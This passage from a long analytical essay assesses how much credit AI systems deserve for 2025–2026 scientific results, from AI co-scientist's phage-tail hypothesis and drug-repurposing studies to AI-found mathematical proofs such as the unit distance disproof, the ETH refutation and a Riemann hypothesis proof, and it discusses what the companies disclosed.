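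A typical phage has a capsid, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI can make its own capsid but no tail, so it has to use the tail of a phage. Any one phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, so researchers wanted to know how the same kinds of cf-PICI had got into many different species.

Penadés, Costa and their colleagues had found in laboratory experiments how cf-PICIs spread between bacterial species. A bacterium releases cf-PICI capsids that contain DNA but have no tails and cannot infect anything on their own. Outside the cell, these capsids can join with tails from phages of different species. The tail determines which bacteria the combined particle can enter.

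*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI co-scientist's highest-ranked hypothesis matched the researchers' own finding that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says that the researchers gave the system only their question, an introduction and a list of references, and that it could not have read the finding because they had held it back over a pending patent.

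In Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, Penadés recalls that he was shocked and emailed Google to ask whether it had access to the team's computer. The system's other four leading hypotheses also made sense to him, including one the team had never thought of. Gottweis and colleagues say that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories, but these have received less attention than the one whose answer the team already knew.

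The result is less surprising because the team had included its own 2023 paper in the material it gave the system. That paper reported that this family of elements takes phage tails to spread in nature. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that capsids could also pick up tails outside the cell. The material therefore contained the central idea, and the system needed to extend it from the tails of one phage to those of many. Penadés acknowledged that "everything was already published, but in different bits."

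Giving less weight to the supposed restriction to a single cell may even have helped the model. The researchers had a reason to rule out tails from elsewhere, which may have delayed them. An outsider who knew the 2023 paper but not that assumption might also have reached the answer quickly. Nobody has published a test in which phage specialists who did not know the result answered the same question from the same material, so it is hard to say how difficult the final step was.

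Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge. In Horizons, she calls the study "more of a showcase paper". This criticism is fair because the team chose one question to which it already knew the answer, and one correct answer cannot show how often the system would be right about open questions. A stronger test would measure how often the system fails on dozens of unpublished results from different laboratories.

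The test has an advantage over the drug studies. The model cannot look up an unpublished result, and the people judging its answer do not need to wait years for an experiment. Penadés says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that this is why the team gave the model a question they had already explored.

Comparisons of the time taken are less useful because the researchers and the AI did different work. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* contrasts years of human work with a matter of days for the AI, but the human work included recognising the puzzle, establishing the facts in the 2023 paper and showing by experiment that the mechanism exists. AI co-scientist was given the question and only proposed plausible answers. Experiments were needed to show that its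 first hypothesis was better than its fifth.

### Robin and C2S-Scale

*Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day as the paper on AI co-scientist. FutureHouse, a non-profit organisation, built Robin with OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It differs from AI co-scientist mainly in that it also analyses experimental data and uses the results in its next round of hypotheses. Its main agents are Crow and Falcon, which work with the literature, and Finch, which analyses data (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026). People carried out the experiments and confirmed the analysis.

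FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear debris, which they do less well in this disease. After a first round of drug tests, it suggested measuring gene activity to find out why the best candidate worked, and the measurements pointed to a possible new drug target. Robin then proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which helped laboratory-grown cells clear more debris.

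Nature Asia reports that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil, Robin's candidate, for this condition. Eye researchers had studied its drug class, the ROCK inhibitors, for years, so the new idea was to match this drug to this disease. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) similarly describes the hypotheses from both systems as largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. That description fits the drug studies but not the question about bacterial DNA.

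Robin's published results cover more of the research cycle than those of AI co-scientist. Nobody has tested the two systems on the same disease with the same experiments, and they used different models, so the results don't show which system produces better hypotheses.

C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University announced in October 2025, is less clearly a general-purpose model. Its developers took language models from Google's open Gemma family and trained them further on data from tens of millions of cells, with each cell represented as a "sentence" of gene names that starts with the most active gene. The largest version has 27 billion parameters.

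The researchers used C2S-Scale to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs to find one that would increase antigen presentation, the process that makes tumour cells visible to the immune system, but only when a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model identified silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug. In laboratory tests on human cells of a type absent from the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a modest one. Together they increased antigen presentation by roughly 50%.

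This was a more specific prediction than "drug A works for disease B", because the model had to predict when the drug would fail as well as when it would work. But it is weaker evidence of what general-purpose models can do than the other cases, because extra training on cell data was central to the method and C2S-Scale predicted gene activity rather than reasoning about published papers.

None of these candidates has become a treatment. The teams behind AI co-scientist and Robin wrote in May 2026 that their candidates still needed preclinical tests and clinical trials, and no follow-up studies in animals or patients appear to have been published. The trials of binimetinib and pacritinib in leukaemia patients took place before AI co-scientist existed, so they are not follow-ups.

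### Choosing five drugs from thirty

In the leukaemia study, experts chose five of the 30 proposals for testing, and three worked. The other 25 remained untested, so the success rate of the full list could be anywhere from 10% (three in 30) to 93% (28 in 30). With an automatic evaluator, researchers can calculate how often the model succeeds from the records.

The experts' share of the credit depends on how many of the 30 drugs would have worked, which is unknown. If 18 would have worked, a random choice of five would also have given three successes on average, so the experts added nothing to the success rate. If only three would have worked, a random choice of five would have included all three about once in 400 attempts, so the experts did most of the selection and the ranking was a poor guide to which drugs would work.

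Researchers could measure what the system adds by testing all 30 drugs on the same cells, or five random ones alongside the experts' five. They could also have the experts choose another five from a list made by an ordinary literature search. These tests would be practical because testing approved drugs on cell lines is cheap compared with a clinical trial.

For some biological tasks, laboratory tests can directly evaluate a model's proposals. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to propose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing a test protein was 40% below the previous best. This process worked because protein yield can be measured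 quickly and expressed as a single number. There is no comparable measurement of whether a drug is safe and effective in patients with liver disease, so researchers have to select a few candidates long before they know which ones work.

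## Proofs found by models without mathematical guidance

A mathematical proof is easier to judge than a hypothesis about a drug, since a reader or a proof assistant can check whether a finished proof is correct. But proofs are harder to find than cap sets or circle packings in one respect, because no simple program can score how close a failed proof came. For this reason, the FunSearch paper named theorem proving as a task unsuited to its method.

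In 2026, general-purpose models proved major open results when people gave them a problem but no mathematical ideas. The best-known cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Physical Superintelligence (PSI), and used from one to about 10,000 agents. People still chose the problems, sometimes told a model to try again, and prepared the results for release. The companies differ in how much of this human involvement they disclose.

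### The unit distance problem

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. A finer grid can give more. Among points with whole-number coordinates, every point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, such as the point 5 steps to the right or the one 3 to the right and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs.

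Other distances give even more, because some numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways. Erdős showed that the best choice gives

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

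On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n*, the model's construction gives *n* points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where δ is a positive constant. The proof gave no value for δ, but Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, showed that 0.014 works. For sets of any realistic size, this bound is weaker than the old grids' bound. With $10^{24}$ points, $n^{1.014}$ is about 2.2*n*, compared with 6*n* for the grid above. But the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit, and for large enough *n* the new construction has more unit distances than the grids.

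OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems as a test. According to the company, it had not built a scaffold to search through proof strategies or aimed the model at this problem in particular. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, describes the mathematics as coming from the model "in one shot". People then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine, to check the proof.

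"One shot" describes the successful run, and earlier runs may have failed. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text it wrote while reasoning. The announcement does not give the prompt, the cost or the number of problems in the collection.

### From grids to number fields

The model's construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers, called Gaussian integers, can be multiplied together and have their own primes. The new proof replaces them with numbers from larger systems called number fields. In the fields it uses, every number has *f* coordinates, each a point in a plane, and *f* can be arbitrarily large.

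The proof takes every number that has a certain fixed denominator and lies in a bounded region. It keeps only one coordinate of each number, which gives a point in the plane. Some numbers in the field have size 1 in every coordinate. Whenever two numbers in the region differ by one of these, their points are 1 apart.

Suppose that the region contains at most $A^f$ numbers and at least $B^f$ such pairs. The number of pairs is then at least

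$$n^{\log B/\log A}.$$

If *B* is larger than *A*, the exponent is above 1. As *f* grows, the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount, provided *A* and *B* do not change.

The difficulty is that in most sequences of number fields, the numbers become more thinly spread as *f* grows, which leaves fewer pairs. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives a sequence, called an infinite class field tower, where the spread stays bounded. The proof also needs many numbers of size 1. It gets them by forming many products of primes, sorting these into a limited number of classes, and taking ratios of products in the class that has the most. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument for another purpose.

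Number theorists already knew all these tools. According to Alon and colleagues, a novel step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit instead of working in one fixed field. The abridged chain of thought gives some idea of how the model got there. The model reasoned that the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, possibly of enormous degree, and that this might be a source of counterexamples, then wrote that "number fields deserve a closer look."

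### What a hint would have been worth

Tim Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is *k* bits long and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly $2^k+t$, because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible sets of that length.

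Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalise the best known construction. The third, which Will Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes bounded. Gowers guesses that these and any further hints would be fairly short in total, and much shorter than those needed for the 2010s proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances.

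The first hint, to look for a disproof rather than a proof, is only one bit of information. But it would have been unusually valuable, because most experts believed the conjecture and Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a prompt asks the model to disprove the conjecture, which gives it this hint, or only to settle the question.

Thomas Bloom attributes the model's success to patience and breadth. He argues that a person would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough class field theory to finish. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman similarly argues that models can keep working on difficult problems for longer "without getting overwhelmed".

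Gowers was relieved that the result was a counterexample, because a model might find one by trying many things and getting lucky, without a major new idea. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, had also wondered in May whether this was a special case, suggesting that it might be rare for an interesting problem to have a counterexample built from known mathematics. By September he had given up this view in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026), where he added that perhaps 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. Later results support his change of mind, as only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release had counterexamples as their answers.

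### Ten problems for under $2,000 each

At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. No one had made progress on the main questions in these problems for at least a decade. OpenAI produced the solutions with an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely, reports that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at less than $2,000.

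That figure is based on the number of tokens used and the prices customers paid for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not show what OpenAI spent. It also excludes unsolved problems. If OpenAI had spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, the average cost per solution would have been $20,000. OpenAI did not say how many problems it tried.

OpenAI released formal proofs in Lean and a paper describing the solutions. It also released a model's reconstruction of how each proof was found, based on reasoning that OpenAI has not published. The reconstruction may help readers understand the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about the process than the reasoning itself, because the model could have left out dead ends or made the path look more direct than it was. Willison considered the disclosure decent but wanted to see the prompts, which OpenAI had not included.

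### Zeros of the Riemann zeta function

The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. An unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2% while trying to prove the whole hypothesis.

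According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each take on part of a task. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

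Sumner contributed little else except messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These contain no mathematics, so they are not expert guidance, but Anthropic thinks they helped the model overcome its initial scepticism about whether it could make progress. Sumner also chose to continue after 650 ideas had failed.

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they required assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use these techniques without assuming it. Claude obtained the new bound by combining their results with work from a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

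The proof uses a quadratic form, which behaves like a large symmetric matrix, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then uses an inequality to estimate the number of directions from two totals. In the simplest inequality of this type, if the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to a positive number *T* and their squares add up to *S*, at least $T^2/S$ of them are positive. An inequality like this can show that many zeros are on the line without locating any of them. Anthropic considers the main step to be treating the positive and negative directions together.

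Claude's subagents looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to check that it was new. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, another employee worked with Claude to formalise it in Lean, and two outside experts examined the paper. Anthropic also published transcripts, so outsiders can check what Sumner wrote. The company's announcement gives the number of tokens but not the price.

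Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof it released in November replaced the 67.2% with 100%.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results. They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another result lowers the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*×*n* matrices to about $n^{2.25}$, from the $n^{2.37}$ that theorists had reached. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model only as internal and links to the announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof from September.

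Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. They point out that an average this low rules out teams of thousands of agents.

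According to OpenAI, at least one proof did not come from its standard procedure. That proof, in a 199-page paper, shows that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, the strongest result of its kind before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computing.

The figure for a single run can also understate the work behind a result. One proof in the release shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, so the work behind it includes the work on those results.

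OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. For the others, outsiders cannot check whether the prompt specified which answer to look for or suggested a method. OpenAI also gave the number of problems it had tried, which it had not done in August.

People seem to have done much less work before the October release than before the one in May, when mathematicians had digested and shortened a single proof. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the unique games conjecture for years but could not read the paper without help from AI.

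Reports disagree on the size of the release mainly because some count manuscripts and others count problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) gives 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

The totals also vary with the date, because OpenAI can change the online repository that holds the papers. Leech and colleagues noted three withdrawn proofs within four days. Two weeks after the release, Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) put the number of papers at 712. The figure of 377 appears in Hunt's *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (2026), a 26 October article about a later batch. The article presents 377 as the size of that batch, but it is probably a running total of the problems in the repository.

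### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The later batch included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each condition mentions three variables and holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every condition hold.

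Trying every choice takes $2^n$ attempts, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 variables. Earlier algorithms were faster but still took exponential time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, where *c* is a positive constant that may be small but does not depend on *n*.

Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with *n* variables and *m* conditions, OpenAI's algorithm takes at most

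$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The first factor is comparatively small. In the second, *n* is multiplied by a fraction that tends to 0, so no fixed *c* works and the hypothesis is false.

The fraction falls very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would be 1 for $n=2^{16}$, 0.75 for $n=2^{64}$ and 0.5 for $n=2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. No computer could store such a formula, so the algorithm has no practical use as it stands.

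The refutation has a large effect on theory because researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. For example, they had shown that if the hypothesis is true, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network takes exponential time. That conclusion may still be correct, but this argument no longer supports it. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

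Both companies' algorithms count the solutions of a formula, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. It may seem strange that solving a harder problem helps, but counting turns a question of logic into one of algebra. Let $C_j(x)$ be 1 if the choice of values *x* satisfies condition *j*, and 0 otherwise. The number of solutions is

$$\sum_x\prod_j C_j(x),$$

because the product is 1 only when every condition holds. Computed term by term, this sum has $2^n$ terms. Algebra sometimes allows shortcuts through such sums, as Strassen's method does for matrix multiplication.

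Anthropic's paper cites earlier research that connects these subjects, including a 2024 theorem by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski. They showed that a conjecture about tensors, the tables of numbers that also describe matrix multiplication, contradicts a conjecture that another problem takes exponential time. The idea that algebraic shortcuts might disprove a hypothesis of this kind had therefore already been published.

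Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof with weaker bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement on AI, which says that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore constructions and formalise sketches, but that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own.

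### Two laboratories with the same result

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and Anthropic's paper followed. According to the paper's page, the text is mainly AI-generated, and people understood some parts of it.

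The statement leaves out the prompt and the number of failed runs. As with the unit distance problem, it matters a lot whether the prompt asked for a refutation. Researchers had built a large body of work on the hypothesis, so being told to look for a faster algorithm would have been a valuable hint. "No human input" presumably means no input after the prompt.

The two results make it unlikely that either laboratory succeeded through rare luck. If a run had only a one-in-a-million chance of finding such an algorithm, two companies would be very unlikely to find one in the same month unless they had made an enormous number of attempts. Anthropic's successful run was also small, using fewer than half as many tokens as its work on the zeta zeros. By October, the problem was probably well within the reach of the strongest models.

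They also suggest that the two models had something in common, and the most obvious candidate is the published literature. If the necessary ideas were already in print and only needed combining, any sufficiently capable model could have combined them. In that case, no particular model or scaffold was essential, and more of the credit would belong to earlier research.

The companies may have worked separately but not fully independently. They follow each other's announcements, and by 6 October OpenAI had shown that models could solve very hard problems with a few hours of computing. That gave every competitor a reason to try famous problems, including this one, even if no mathematical ideas passed between them.

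The same thing happened on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds for computing the permanent of an *n*×*n* matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. Anthropic proved that this takes at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3}n))$ additions and multiplications, and OpenAI proved that it takes at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4}n))$.

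Anthropic's bound is stronger, which suggests that neither company had simply copied the other's argument. The timing is less informative, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to release it as soon as a competitor publishes the same result. The two discoveries may therefore have been weeks apart.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth forever or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which announced a proof that singularities can occur.

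Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents running on a model not available to the public found the proof. They took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

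If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 years. The average result in the October release took a tiny fraction of that time, although an hour of one agent's work and an hour of ChatGPT Pro use different amounts of computing.

Quanta Magazine says that mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents, which makes this case less clear than the others. This could mean that they started the run and waited, or that they chose which approaches should get more agents. Deciding to move 1,000 agents from one approach to another is an important mathematical judgement, even if nobody tells the agents how to prove anything.

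### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November, PSI used several instances of a non-public Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers. The best-known quantum algorithms exploit a pattern in the input. For instance, Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers finds how often a hidden pattern repeats. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could also be much faster than classical computers on random inputs, which almost never have such patterns.

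They reduced this to a question about polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, considers a polynomial *p* of degree *d* whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the variance of *p* on random inputs is at least some fixed amount, then some variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*). The influence of a variable is how much *p* changes, on average, when that variable flips.

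The average of *n* variables, for example, has degree 1, and no variable has much influence when *n* is large. It does not violate the conjecture, because its variance is 1/(4*n*), which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. The polynomial that equals the first variable has a variance of 1/4, but that variable has a large influence.

A quantum algorithm that reads its input *q* times accepts with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2*q*. If such a polynomial always has an influential variable, an ordinary computer can read that variable, substitute its value and look for the next one. After a moderate number of steps, the answer is almost settled for most inputs. The theorem therefore implies that quantum computers have at most a polynomial advantage on yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Aaronson writes that most experts had not expected a larger one.

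PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits the proof to a research system that the company developed in-house and ran on its own infrastructure. PSI also formalised the whole proof in Lean. The result came from one company's scaffold and another company's model, so it would be a good case for measuring what each contributed, but outsiders cannot do this because they lack access to the model.

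### What coordination can add

Running ten thousand agents that never communicate is a form of repeated sampling, as in the one-in-a-million example. Coordination helps only if the agents use each other's results or avoid repeating each other's work.

Dividing a long proof among agents that share their results could make success much more likely. Suppose that a proof needs five lemmas (intermediate results), and that an agent has a 1% chance of proving each. An agent has a 1 in 10 billion chance of proving all five in one attempt, so 10,000 agents working separately have about a one-in-a-million chance that any of them succeeds. Now suppose that the agents split into five groups of 2,000, one for each lemma, and share what they prove. The chance that a given group fails is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion, so the agents are almost certain to complete the proof.

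Much of this gain comes from keeping partial results, which a single agent can also do. An agent that saved each lemma it proved would need about 100 attempts per lemma, or 500 in total. Using 10,000 agents would mainly make the work faster. The example also assumes that someone already knows which five lemmas to prove, and finding them may be the hardest part. The agents also need a reliable way to check each lemma, because a false one could mislead every group that relies on it.

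The published cases do not isolate the effect of coordination. In its first session on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude tried 650 ideas and found nothing. In the second, it used about 60 subagents and found the new bound, but it also had Sumner's encouragement and explored ideas in much more depth. A single agent with the same number of tokens might have found the bound too.

Comparing the Navier–Stokes proof with the October release is more interesting, since OpenAI's link suggests that both used the same model. One agent was enough for most of the October results, including some that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so a major discovery does not require large-scale coordination. Navier–Stokes may still have required it, since it could be a much harder problem for the model than a typical October problem.

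A direct test of coordination would give the Navier–Stokes problem to the same model in three setups with equal total computing: one agent with a very long run, 10,000 agents working separately, and 10,000 agents sharing results. Nobody appears to have published such a test, which would be expensive even for OpenAI. A cheaper version could use a few dozen of the October problems that one agent had failed to solve. If agents that shared results solved many of them and separate agents with the same budget did not, the difference would be due to coordination.

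## Proofs found by a mathematician and a model together

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he discovered while working with Claude. Unlike most results in OpenAI's October release, this proof took about six weeks, and an expert chose much of what to try. The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's own short announcement, in which he credits Claude with the most surprising step and includes a timeline that Claude compiled.

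### What the hypothesis says about primes

The Riemann zeta function starts as a sum over all whole numbers:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots$$

Leonhard Euler found that the sum that defines the zeta function equals a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about the zeta function are therefore also facts about primes. The sum settles on a value only when *s* is larger than 1, but mathematicians have extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2.

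Primes become rarer at a known average rate, which gives an estimate of how many there are below any number *x*. The zeros determine how much the true count can differ from that estimate. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the error is at most about $x^\theta$, apart from smaller factors. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$. OpenAI's October theorem, which put *θ* at 7/8, limits the error there to the order of $10^{21}$, or about 5% of the count. The Riemann hypothesis would lower this to the order of $10^{12}$, less than one part in ten billion.

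Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof confirms them all, but the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority already follow from OpenAI's weaker theorem, which came a few weeks earlier.

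Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about the zeros of Dirichlet *L*-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed by their remainders when divided by a fixed number, for example how many primes end in 7.

### An argument that others had published

One of the papers OpenAI released on 6 October proves that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, which would be zeros of a Dirichlet *L*-function extremely close to 1. The paper was redundant because the 7/8 theorem in the same release also rules out such zeros. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, states that theorem for every Dirichlet *L*-function. Alpöge was interested in the method of the Landau–Siegel paper, although its result is weaker.

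Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist*, describes that method as an interpolation determinant argument. Arguments of this type construct a number and show that it is small, but also that many primes divide it, so it must be large unless it is zero. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is at least 210. Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, replaces the determinant but keeps the central device, polynomials whose values are divisible by many primes.

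Alpöge recognised this as a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in the 1960s for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue concerns equations in finite arithmetic, where only remainders after division by a prime *p* matter. For example, the equation $y^2=x^3+x+1$ has about *p* solutions in this arithmetic, and the theorem guarantees that the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most $2\sqrt p$. For a prime near one million, this bound is about 2,000.

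Stepanov's method constructs a nonzero polynomial that is zero at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so there are at most *D* solutions. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity *m* at each solution, as $(x-1)^m$ has at 1, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions.

Alpöge read OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's without multiplicity. Multiplicity shows up in a polynomial's derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and the nearest counterpart is divisibility by higher powers of a prime. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is at least 210, and one divisible by their squares is at least 44,100. The timeline entry for 9 October concerns this kind of divisibility. Much of the later work was a search for a form of multiplicity strong enough for the Riemann hypothesis.

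Someone other than Alpöge evidently found the link to Stepanov within about two weeks. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) cites a version, dated 21 October, of a note with "Stepanov-type" in its title. GPT-6 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 produced the note's mathematics and text, though a person may have suggested the connection to them.

### The toy setting

Alpöge recalls steering the work towards a combination of two ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem of the same kind, apparently in finite arithmetic again. A footnote to the announcement sketches a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne that greatly extends the result about counting solutions. According to the timeline, this idea dates from 19 October or later.

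The proof calculates one sum in two ways, which gives

$$qN=M_k+R.$$

Here *q* is the number of elements in the finite arithmetic, $M_k$ comes from the quantity that the theorem bounds, and *R* is a remainder that Fourier analysis shows to be small. The main idea is that *N* and $M_k$ have opposite signs. If $M_k$ is 100, for example, then *qN* is negative, so *R* must be below −100. $M_k$ is therefore never larger in size than *R*, and any bound on the size of *R* also applies to $M_k$.

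Zhang has since written out the argument for mathematicians in *On an elementary proof of Weil II* (2026), because an AI-generated account was hard to follow. According to Zhang, only the analytic core is elementary, and the theorem already had three proofs. Readers can now use Zhang's note instead of the announcement for the mathematics of this step, but they still have to rely on the announcement for the claim that Alpöge led the way to it.

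### A chain of √*X* theta lifts

On 20 October Alpöge and Claude settled on the von Mangoldt sum, a standard weighted count of primes that adds up the logarithm of *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to a limit *X*. They then needed an analogue of the multiplicity used in Stepanov's method.

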